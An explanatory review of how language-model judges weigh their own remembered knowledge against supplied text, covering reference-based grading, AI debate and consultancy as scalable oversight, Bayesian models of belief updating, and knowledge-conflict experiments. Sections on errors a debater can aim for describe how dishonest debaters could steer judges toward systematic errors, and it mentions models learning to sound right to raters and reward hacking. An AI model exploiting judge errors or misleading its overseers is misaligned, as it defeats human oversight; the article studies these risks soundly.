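# Conflicts between what a language-model judge remembers and the evidence it is shown

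## Two sources for a verdict: the judge's memory and the text

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers now use these models as judges, to decide whether another model's answer is correct or which of two answers is better. A judge can draw on what it learned in training and on the text that the people running the evaluation give it. These two sources usually agree, but when they don't, the verdict can depend on which one the judge follows.

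Suppose that in a novel, Napoleon wins the Battle of Waterloo, which he actually lost in June 1815 to the Duke of Wellington's army and the Prussians. If a reader asks who won according to the text, the right answer is Napoleon, as the last chapter shows. But a language model has also processed a great many sentences in which Wellington wins, and one page of fiction may not outweigh them.

### What a model remembers

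Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. To predict well what follows "the victor at Waterloo was", the model has to store the name somewhere in those numbers. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes the result as statistical associations between fragments of text. In this view, knowing a fact means giving one answer a high probability, p(answer | question). Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can recall without consulting any text. "Memory" is a more convenient name for it, but does not imply a human faculty.

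To study how language models store facts, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small network of 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's birthplace, university, employer and a few other attributes. The network first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then stalled, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it learned who had studied where. The researchers tested it on sentence patterns it had never seen for the person in question, so a correct prediction meant that it had stored the fact and had not just memorised a sentence. Earlier work on the same kind of network locates the stored facts in its feed-forward layers, which behave roughly like a lookup table: the network assembles the person's name, uses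 it as a key, and then selects the attribute that the sentence calls for.

As soon as the network had learned facts about some people, it also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. When the researchers trained it further on new people, its memory of facts about the earlier ones quickly decayed. So a model can be confidently wrong, and its developers cannot easily correct it by training it on a few more facts afterwards.

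A judge, however, usually has to recognise the right answer among candidates, which is easier for models than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to open models from four families and found that the models could consistently verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap also appears in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted the correct score in 80% of cases when shown it and rejected a wrong score in 88%.

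The same experiments suggest that a model can remember more than one answer. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training sentences, the models gave the new answer to an open question but still confirmed both the old and new answers when asked about each. The remembered answer is therefore different from the judge's prior. The remembered answer is the one a model gives when asked the question without the text, while the prior is the probability the judge gives each answer on offer before it sees any evidence or argument. The two agree for Waterloo, where the remembered answer is "Wellington" and the prior heavily favors Wellington. For a fact that changed during training, the remembered answer may look clear-cut even though the prior is close to even.

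### Context and conflict

Context is the text supplied to the model along with the question, such as a passage, a set of quotations or a reference answer for a grader to use. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. Researchers also use the term more broadly. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) adopts an existing division into conflicts between context and memory, conflicts among several supplied passages, and inconsistencies within a model's own memory. Only the first type is a knowledge conflict in the narrower sense, but debate also involves the second, because the judge receives two arguments that cannot both be right.

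Fiction is probably the least important source of such conflicts in practice, though it is the most obvious. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), a paper on software vulnerabilities, points out that a model's knowledge stops when its training stops. Users then supply newer documents to fill the gap. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, names updated information as a prevalent cause. Private documents can conflict even with up-to-date knowledge, since a firm's internal rules may differ from the industry practice that a model learned in training. Accepted answers can also vary by region. Researchers create conflicts deliberately, by editing a passage or swapping the answer, because a test in which text and memory agree cannot show which one a model used.

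Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, compared the answers that three open models gave from memory with the documents in five question-answering datasets. Mixtral-8x7B's answers disagreed with the documents on 14% of the questions in one trivia dataset and 78% of those in a news dataset. For the smaller Llama2-7B, the figures were 28% and 82%. These models are old, and the counts probably include bad guesses as well as settled beliefs, so the figures are more useful for showing how much disagreement depends on the subject than for estimating how often a current model would disagree with what it reads.

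### The judge as grader

A model judge's simplest job is to score a single response or choose between two. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the second task as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the responses. In either format, developers can add a reference answer, which the judge must treat as correct. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reference is particularly useful for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

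Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the procedure as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the judge takes a question q, a reference answer r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v of correct or incorrect. For the Waterloo novel, q is "According to the text, who won?", r is "Napoleon", and c might be a pupil's sentence, "The French carried the day under Napoleon." An ideal judge marks the pupil correct without needing to know who won in 1815, because the reference is meant to replace the judge's own view. In practice, judges often mark a candidate wrong when it matches a reference that conflicts with what they remember.

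This is the simplest form of the conflict, in which the judge has a one-line text, an instruction to defer to it, and nobody arguing the other side. All three conditions are different in a debate.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate because people train AI systems by judging their behavior, and this fails when a task is too complicated for the judge to assess directly. In a debate, two equally capable systems argue against each other, and each has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. A weaker judge can then find the truth, provided that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

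Debate in this sense always has a judge who takes no side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that other researchers use the word for a different method, in which groups of models discuss a question and then vote.

The version that matters most for conflicts between memory and text comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). It would work like this for the novel.

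1. The experimenters take a question with two possible answers and assign one to each debater. One model must argue for Napoleon and the other for Wellington, whatever either would have answered if left alone.
2. Both debaters receive the whole novel. The judge receives only the question and the two answers. This makes it a hidden-text debate, in which the judge learns about the source only what the debaters quote or say.
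3. The debate lasts three rounds. In each round both debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words apiece, knowing the earlier rounds but not what the opponent is writing now.
4. Either debater may quote the novel. Software compares each quotation with the source and marks it as verified if it matches word for word. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotes.
5. After the last round the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Model judges tend to favour one position on the page, so Khan and colleagues ran each judgement a second time with the debaters' order reversed.

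The verified quote ties the debate to the text. Irving and colleagues had already seen the need for something like it. They noted that if a source is too large for the judge, debaters can reveal small parts of it, but only if those parts cannot be false. Without such evidence, two debaters could argue forever about a coin toss that the judge cannot see.

Verification shows only that the quoted words appear in the novel. The judge must still decide whether they are true and whether they settle the question. The debater arguing for Napoleon might quote the closing scene: "At dusk the Duke gave up his sword, and the Emperor rode on to Brussels." The debater arguing for Wellington can also quote accurately, perhaps an English officer's boast from chapter two that the Duke has never lost a battle and will not lose this one. Or it can appeal to history, suggesting that the surrender scene must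 be a dream or a rumour because everybody knows how Waterloo ended. That argument would be weak if the judge had never heard of Waterloo. But if the judge remembers Wellington's victory, the debater whose answer the novel contradicts starts with an advantage that its opponent has to overcome using quotations alone.

Experimenters measure how well a judge can answer from memory with a no-text baseline, which is its accuracy when it sees only the question and the answer options. For an obscure story with two plausible answers, this should be near 50%. On questions like the Waterloo one, a judge answering from memory would score close to zero, because its memory would lead it to the wrong option nearly every time.

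Other studies change parts of the procedure. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human judges state a probability for each answer before the debate and at every turn. The judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so judges could expect the highest score by reporting their real beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also record beliefs beforehand, but they hide no text and instead use debaters who are more capable than the judges. Elasky and colleagues let one model propose its own answer and a critic agree or disagree with it, while the judge sees the whole problem.

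Debate is also used in training as well as testing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Google Gemini model write solutions to mathematics problems and criticise them in turn, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They sampled the judge eight times, rewarded the solver with the fraction of votes in its favour and gave the critic the rest. Mathematics problems involve no conflict with a source text, but the judge's verdicts determine the rewards. If a judge in such a system voted from memory and ignored the quotations, the debaters would learn to argue for whatever the judge already believed.

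### Consultancy

Experimenters test what the second debater contributes by removing it. In the resulting procedure, called consultancy, a single model argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, to a judge who may question it. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned the wrong answer half the time and doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge had as much to read per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training assistants. In that method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn high ratings, so it learns to sound right if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

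Elasky and colleagues object that consultancy may be too easy to beat, since it forces a model to defend answers it would not endorse. They prefer open consultancy, a variant in which the model argues for its own answer.

In the Waterloo question, a consultant arguing for Napoleon will show the judge the surrender scene, which the judge must weigh against its memory, but a consultant arguing for Wellington will not mention it. In the second case, the judge can ask how the battle ends, but nobody will correct an evasive reply, and everything the judge hears fits what it remembers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces many of the errors in consultancies between humans to this sort of concealment. In a debate, one side always has a motive to present the decisive passage, so a judge that still picks Wellington has had the chance to see the evidence against him, unless Napoleon's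 debater failed to find it.

### True, supported by the text, remembered

The example separates three things that usually agree: what is true, what the supplied text supports, and what the judge remembers. The text-correct answer is the one the supplied text supports, whether or not it is true. The table varies the source and the judge's memory to show how the three can differ.

| Version of the example | True | Text-correct | Remembered | Knowledge conflict? |
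|---|---|---|---|---|
| History book; judge knows the battle | Wellington | Wellington | Wellington | No |
| Novel; judge knows the battle | Wellington | Napoleon | Wellington | **Yes** |
| History book; judge has the battle wrong | Wellington | Wellington | Napoleon | **Yes** |
| Novel; judge has the battle wrong | Wellington | Napoleon | Napoleon | No |
| Novel; judge credits the Tsar | Wellington | Napoleon | Tsar Alexander | **Yes**, though the remembered answer is not on offer in the debate |
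| Novel about an invented battle | No fact of the matter | The invented victor | Nothing | No |

Memory and evidence conflict in the rows marked "yes", mainly the second and third. Researchers mostly build the second case, because editing a text is far easier than planting a false belief in a model. The third is the one that matters for supervising strong systems, where people fear that the judge is mistaken and the evidence is right. In both cases the quotations support one answer and the judge's memory supports the other, so researchers can use an altered text in place of a mistaken judge.

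It is an imperfect stand-in. In the second row the judge's memory is accurate, and whether relying on it counts as an error depends on the wording of the question. Without "According to the text", the right answer to "Who won at Waterloo?" is Wellington, so a judge that ignores the novel is correct. Sun and colleagues likewise note that some tasks call for the supplied passage alone, some for the model's own knowledge, and some for both. In the third row the judge is wrong with either wording, because the history book gives the right answer to both versions of the question.

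A verdict for Wellington that contradicts the novel doesn't prove that memory caused the error either. The debater arguing for Napoleon may have missed the surrender scene, or the judge may have favoured whichever side spoke first. The cleanest check would be to rerun the debate with the battle and the generals renamed, so that the judge remembers nothing relevant, and see whether the verdict changes.

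## Theory: how a prior belief can outweigh quoted evidence

A judge that remembers Wellington's victory can read the surrender scene correctly, accept the quotation as genuine, and still vote for Wellington. Probability theory leads to the same verdict if the judge's prior probability for Wellington is high enough, and a short calculation shows how high that probability must be.

### A model of the verdict

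The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a quotation is the probability that it would turn up if one answer were right, divided by the probability that it would turn up if the other were. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

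log-odds of the verdict = log-odds of the prior + w × log(likelihood ratio)

Every term refers to the text-correct answer, which is Napoleon in the novel. The weight w is an addition to Bayes' rule. A judge with w = 1 follows the rule exactly, and a judge with w = 0.5 counts evidence at half its proper strength. The judge votes for Napoleon if that answer's final probability is above 50%. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses the unweighted version for debates in which each argument is independent evidence. For a language model, the formula only illustrates how prior belief and quoted evidence might combine.

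Suppose the judge gives Napoleon a 5% chance of being the correct answer before the debate. A quotation with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises his odds from 1/19 to 10/19, or about 34%, and the judge still votes for Wellington. With a ratio of 30, Napoleon reaches 61% and wins. But if the judge gives that quotation half weight, halving the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, Napoleon reaches only 22%.

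| Prior for the text-correct answer | After ratio 10 | After ratio 30 | After ratio 30 at half weight | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 97% | 85% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 71% | 88% | 58% | 4 | 16 |
| 5% | 34% | 61% | 22% | 19 | 361 |
| 1% | 9% | 23% | 5% | 99 | 9,801 |

A likelihood ratio of 30 is strong evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives the ratio that a rational reader should assign to a source of known reliability. When there are only two possible answers, a source that is right with probability r has a ratio of r/(1 − r), so a ratio of 30 corresponds to a source that is right about 97% of the time. Even that source would only just persuade a judge that was 95% sure of the opposite answer.

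More quotations help if they are independent. If two quotations each have a ratio of 10, their combined ratio is 100, which raises the probability of Napoleon from 5% to 84%. Two sentences from the same surrender scene add much less than that, because anything that explains away the first probably explains away the second. Language models may also give less weight to each additional piece of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models learning from examples in a prompt with the same kind of sum, and includes a term that makes the total evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples.

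### Defending the remembered answer

In this model, Wellington's debater needs to cast only a little doubt on the evidence, because the judge's prior already favors Wellington. Suppose a passage like the surrender scene would appear in 60% of novels in which Napoleon wins and in 2% of novels in which Wellington does. The likelihood ratio is 30, which raises the judge's probability that Napoleon wins from about 5% to 61%. Wellington's debater then suggests that the scene is only a dream. The judge doesn't have to believe this. If the suggestion raises the 2% to just 4%, the ratio falls to 15 and the probability falls to 44%. A judge that began at even odds would still give Napoleon 94% after the same suggestion.

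The debater arguing for Napoleon can reply, perhaps by quoting the next morning's chapter to show that nobody was dreaming. But a debate has a fixed number of rounds, and the reply's success depends on finding the right passage. Khan and colleagues traced most of their human judges' mistakes in debates to a poor performance by the debater with the correct answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. A weak quotation with a likelihood ratio of 3 would still bring a judge with no prior knowledge to 75% confidence in Napoleon, but it would leave the judge that remembers Wellington at 14%.

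Kovařík and Carey show when evidence is enough to overcome a judge's prior belief. In their simplest model, feature debate, each argument reveals one true fact about the world, and the judge hears at most N facts from each side. They leave out lies because an opponent would point them out and the judge could check. If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the judge reaches the truth. If it depends on more, the judge is no longer guaranteed to reach the truth, because it fills the gaps from its prior.

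Their judge also starts with the correct probabilities for the different ways the world might be, whereas a judge with a false memory doesn't, so it fills the gaps wrongly. Once Wellington's debater has raised the possibility of a dream, the surrender scene alone doesn't settle the matter. The judge needs a second fact, and each further doubt can require another.

### How much weight models actually give

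The half-weight column describes a stubborn judge. Kawada and Kellis measured something closer to the opposite. They recorded how a model distributed its probability over possible answers to a problem, such as 4 × 28 + 15, and then told it that a tool or a user had proposed a particular value. They fitted the change with a sum like the one above, except that the adjustable weight sits on the prior:

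final log-odds = prior weight × prior log-odds + push from the evidence

A judge that follows Bayes' rule gives its prior belief a weight of 1. Across twelve models and eight subject areas, every measured weight was below 1, meaning the models gave their prior beliefs less influence than Bayes' rule requires. On arithmetic, the weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65.

The balance between the two weights decides the verdict. A judge that weights its prior at 0.4 and the evidence at 0.5 would give Napoleon 63% after the quotation with a ratio of 30, slightly more than the 61% that Bayes' rule gives. A judge that gives the evidence half weight therefore need not stick to the answer it remembers, if it discounts memory even more.

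The measurements probably don't transfer directly to a debate. A calculator's report of a sum differs from a novel's account of a famous battle, and nobody in these experiments argued for the other answer. The weight given to the prior also varied with the model and the subject, and it was greater against a user's sentence than against a tool reporting the same value. However, models adopted a proposed answer more readily if they had already given it some probability. That result fits the Waterloo case, where the debater arguing for Napoleon would find it harder to persuade a judge that had given that answer almost no probability.

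Experimenters can't infer these weights from the judge's stated prior. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows this with sequences of yes-or-no outcomes, for which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. The researchers told a model the underlying rate and then showed it new outcomes. On one question, no amount of evidence moved the model from that rate. On another question with the same Bayesian answer, the rate counted for as much as 54 observations. Two judges that both report 5% for Napoleon could therefore react quite differently to the surrender scene.

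Asking the judge how strong a quotation is doesn't solve the problem either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that updates forecasts by Bayes' rule, using likelihoods from a language model. When asked directly for the log-likelihood ratio, the model gave figures that were inflated and often had the wrong sign. It did better when asked to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

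### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, take a different approach and measure how far a text moves the whole distribution of answers. Let e be an entity such as Waterloo, q(e) a question about it, c a context placed before the question, and a an answer. The persuasion score of the context is

ψ(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) × log [p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e))]

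This score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A score of zero means that the context did not change the distribution.

The susceptibility score belongs to the question and its entity. It averages the persuasion score over contexts, weighting each by its probability p(c):

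χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q(e))

The baseline p(a | q(e)) is the answer distribution averaged over contexts, so susceptibility equals the mutual information between context and answer. This is the number of nats by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero when context has no influence and equals the entropy of the answers when context fully determines the answer.

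A high persuasion score doesn't mean the verdict is correct. If the judge's prior is the baseline, the quotation that raises Napoleon from 5% to 61% scores 1.19 nats. The same quotation scores only 0.55 nats with a judge that goes from 50% to 97%, even though that judge ends up much more confident in the text-correct answer. The score also ignores direction, so a passage that pushes the judge towards Wellington gets a positive score. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) later proposed a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target. For debate, the natural target would be the text-correct answer.

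Du and colleagues tested their scores on Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They took 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, and for each they collected 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to fall as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The gap between real and invented entities generally widened with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference. These results support the idea that quoted evidence sways a judge less on Waterloo than on an invented battle.

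The persuasion scores work better for open questions than for the choice a debate judge makes. For 59% of the open questions, contexts that got the model to repeat their answer scored significantly higher than contexts that didn't, but this was true for only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. Assertive wording ("Definitely, the capital is...") raised the scores mainly on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because the model was responding to the word "definitely" and not to the claim. To save computation, Du and colleagues looked only at the next word fragment, which makes the scores less precise when two answers begin the same way.

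### What an average hides

A judge's overall accuracy says little about how it handles conflict, because memory and text usually agree. If s is the share of questions on which they agree,

overall accuracy = s × accuracy when they agree + (1 − s) × accuracy when they conflict

Suppose a judge's memory agrees with the quoted text on 85% of questions, and the judge gets 97% of those right but only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%, the same as that of a judge that scores 88% on both kinds of question, so overall accuracy doesn't show how badly the first judge does when its memory contradicts the text.

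The average score also depends heavily on the subject. At the rates of disagreement that Kortukov and colleagues found for Mixtral-8x7B, the same judge from the example would score 89% overall on the trivia questions and about 53% on the news questions.

Averages can hide the effect of a debate in the same way. At 85% agreement, a debate could raise accuracy on the agreeing questions from 97% to 100% and cut accuracy on the conflicting ones from 40% to 23% without changing overall accuracy. Carro and colleagues found a similar cancellation after instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Over the debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% where the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% where it was false, so its overall accuracy fell only from 52% to 51%.

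### Errors that a debater can aim for

A low error rate offers less protection when debaters influence what the judge has to decide. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a complex problem into simpler subproblems, and the judge rules only on small questions at the end of the chain. Carro and colleagues report an argument from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) also study recursive debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

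The argument assumes that the errors are systematic. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) expects random errors to average out during training, so it requires only that systematic error stay within some bound. How low that bound must be is an open question. A false memory is a systematic error, since a judge that misremembers Waterloo will probably do so in every debate. The argument also assumes that the dishonest debater can find the errors and steer the debate towards them. That seems plausible when debater and judge are both language models, because models trained on similar text are likely to share many memories.

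*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a judge that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. If μ covers the questions people ordinarily ask, this assumption may well hold and still provide no safety, because trained debaters can concentrate on the strange questions that the judge gets wrong. Even without strange questions, the chance of an error grows with the number of subquestions. If a problem breaks into 100 subquestions and the judge independently gets each one wrong with probability 1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one wrong answer that a dishonest debater could exploit.

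The post proposes a stricter debate. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and her opponent, Bob, may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. Alice wins only if her argument holds up against any set of errors within that limit. A commenter under the post objects that the questions relevant to a particular statement may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that Bob can overwrite every one of them. Questions about how one novel ends would certainly fall within the limit, so Alice could lose while defending the answer that is correct according to the text.

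In a hidden-text debate, the experimenters fix the question and assign the answers, so a debater can steer the debate only by choosing quotations and arguments. Carro and colleagues accept that their experiments, which also used assigned answers, measure average performance and not the worst case that Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial. They also cite the prediction that a majority vote will not remove a bias that all the judges share.

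Kovařík and Carey consider debaters that choose their own answers. They reward each debater for giving an answer close to the judge's final belief, and prove that the best answer matches the belief the judge will hold after both sides have argued as well as they can. If the judge will end up trusting its memory of 1815 over the quoted evidence, the best answer for both debaters is Wellington.

### When memory ought to count

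Treating a vote for Wellington as an error assumes that the judge should have followed the novel. One position is that it should, if the question is about what a text says. A teacher marking a comprehension test or a lawyer reading a contract wants to know what is on the page, and a judge's general knowledge can only get in the way. The other position is that a judge should also use its memory when the question is about what is true. Its memory draws on many sources and a quotation is only one, so ignoring memory would discard evidence. It would also leave the judge with no defence of its own against a debater who invents quotations or selects them misleadingly.

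The novel shows that both can be right, and that the same calculation covers them. For the question "According to the novel, who won?", the relevant prior is the chance that this novel has Napoleon win. Most historical novels keep the real outcomes of famous battles, so 5% might be a sensible starting point. But if the narrator plainly reports Wellington's surrender, the passage might be 600 times more likely in a novel where Napoleon wins than in one where he loses. That raises the probability that Napoleon wins in this novel to 97%. A judge that still prefers Wellington has misjudged the strength of the quotation, perhaps by treating it as evidence about the real battle in 1815.

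For "Who won at Waterloo?", the same quotation has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a novelist can write either ending whoever won the real battle. The judge should therefore keep its belief that Wellington won. It can defer to the text on the first question without forgetting what it knows, but it has to recognise which question the quotation answers.

The harder case is a judge that wrongly remembers a French victory and is shown the history book. Wellington is now the correct answer on either wording, but the judge starts him at 5%. If it gives the book a ratio of 10, the false memory still outweighs it. The caution that would protect the judge from a bad source makes it reject a good one. It may be unable to tell the two apart, because it can assign a false memory as high a probability as a true one.

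A judge has the most reason to trust its memory when quotations can be fabricated. If no software checked the quotations, either debater could invent a surrender scene. A quotation would then be equally likely whichever answer was right, provided the inventions were always convincing, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the judge would be right to rely on its prior. Existing models may not do this well, because a judge can evidently have the knowledge to resist a false claim and fail to use it. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from its own knowledge, and its accuracy was 89% when it was shown passages that agreed with that knowledge but 34% when it was shown plausible passages that disagreed. Kawada and Kellis found that on a set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it went on to adopt it in 93% to 100% of cases.

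Verified quotes rule out invented passages, so the main remaining danger is selective quotation. In the Waterloo debate, the judge's memory is a poor guard against it. The misleading quotation is the English officer's boast that the Duke will not lose, and a judge that remembers Wellington's victory in 1815 will find the boast more convincing than a judge with no knowledge of the battle. The debater arguing for Napoleon is better protection, because it has read the last chapter and can quote it in reply.

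## Question-answering experiments with passages that contradict the model

Most of the evidence on conflicts between memory and context comes from experiments that give a model one question and one or two passages, with no debaters. The usual design has four steps.

1. The experimenters ask a model a question without any text and record its remembered answer.
2. They edit, write or find a passage that supports a different answer.
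3. They put the passage in the prompt and ask the question again.
4. They count how often the new answer matches the passage, how often it matches the remembered answer, and how often it matches neither.

In the Waterloo case, a model that had answered "Wellington" would read the surrender scene and then name the victor again. The standard score is the memorization ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

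where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute answer from the passage. The ratio is 0% for a model that always follows the passage and 100% for one that always follows its memory.

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. A model that answers "Wellington" 10 times, "Napoleon" 30 times and "Blücher" 60 times scores 25%, which makes it look fairly faithful to the passage. Du and colleagues also point out that a low ratio may only mean that the model never learned the original answer, in which case there was no conflict.

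### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing the answer everywhere in a passage with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

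Researchers tested versions of T5, an early language model, after training them further on question-answering data. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time.

These figures mostly concern answers that the researchers had just taught the model, though they led to the view that models rely too much on memory. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of about 30% on questions from its own training set, compared with 1.5% on questions whose answers never occurred in that set. The ratio for familiar answers rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

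Human graders also found only 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. When the researchers made the edits nonsensical by putting a name where a number or date belonged, the model gave its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, which may have been the right response to such passages.

How often a model falls back on memory also depends on the passages it saw in training. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less relevant passages did so more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained with several passages per question rarely fell back on memory, with ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a trivia dataset. A model apparently learns how much to rely on a passage from how useful passages were in training.

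### Fluent passages, and a passage for each side

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the swapped names had caused the earlier result. Changing "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA leaves the mention of the Washington Monument in place, so a model can detect the inconsistency.

The researchers therefore generated the contradicting passages from scratch. They first asked each of eight models to answer each question and write a short background passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers kept a question only if a separate model confirmed that each passage supported its answer, and if the tested model repeated its original answer after reading its own passage. This last check removed weakly held beliefs.

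When the passages contained swapped names, the models often kept their remembered answers, as in the 2021 experiments. When the models saw two fluent passages that both supported the other answer, the memorization ratio was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 on questions about people, places and works.

The ratio rose steeply, to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4, when the models saw one passage for each answer. This setup is the closest these experiments come to a debate transcript. Xie and colleagues call the result confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits an existing belief. But a model that chose between the two passages at random would score 50%, so ChatGPT's 43.0% is not by itself evidence of bias.

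The tests with unequal numbers of passages are more convincing. When two passages supported its remembered answer and one contradicted it, ChatGPT kept that answer 86% of the time. When one supported it and two contradicted it, ChatGPT switched only 70% of the time. GPT-4 kept its answer 91% of the time in the first case and switched only half the time in the second. If the models had simply followed the majority, each would have switched in the second case as often as it kept its answer in the first.

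It is less clear that this preference is a mistake. When two equally strong passages support opposite answers, they cancel out, and a judge that follows Bayes' rule falls back on its prior, so GPT-4 should have chosen its remembered answer nearly every time. The experiment also had no text-correct answer, since the supplied text included both passages. A debate about a novel does have a text-correct answer, so the same preference would produce errors in that setting.

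Two further results matter for debate. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and Waterloo would surely be among them. The effect of passage order varied by model. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when it came second. ChatGPT slightly preferred whichever passage came first, and GPT-4 hardly reacted to the order. Khan and colleagues guard against this effect with a second judgement in which the order is reversed.

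### Claims that are wrong by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in each source document by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing a city such as Miami first to a real nearby city, then to an invented name, then to a joke ("Miameme").

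When the model's memory was right and the document wrong, the models adopted the document's error between 31% of the time (Claude Opus) and 63% of the time (GPT-3.5). They made the opposite error much less often, keeping a wrong remembered answer only 4% to 7% of the time when the document was right.

The further an altered value was from the truth, the less often the models accepted it. GPT-4o remembered a maximum daily dose of 20 mg for one use of the drug olanzapine, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted both the correct 30 mg and a false 45 mg from the document, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their remembered answer. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of that answer lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the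 subject.

Both patterns are in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but the effect of confidence is modest. Even at the steepest slope, a fully certain model would follow the document only 45 percentage points less often than a model with no confidence.

These questions were about what was true, not what a text contained, so doubting an absurd dose was correct. Wu and colleagues found that the prompt can change how far a model defers to the document. When they told GPT-4 to use its reasonable judgement instead of adhering strictly to the text, it followed documents less, and its confidence in its own answer had more effect on whether it followed them.

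A longer prompt can also make a model more likely to rely on its memory. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o kept its correct remembered answer 54% of the time, up from 36%. Claude Opus barely changed. In a debate, a decisive quotation is likewise surrounded by several rounds of other text.

### Real documents that mention the remembered answer

Kortukov and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then showed it a real document containing the right answer. The usual experiment instead contradicts a correct memory with an invented passage. Their model was in the same position as the judge that is wrong about the battle and reads the history book.

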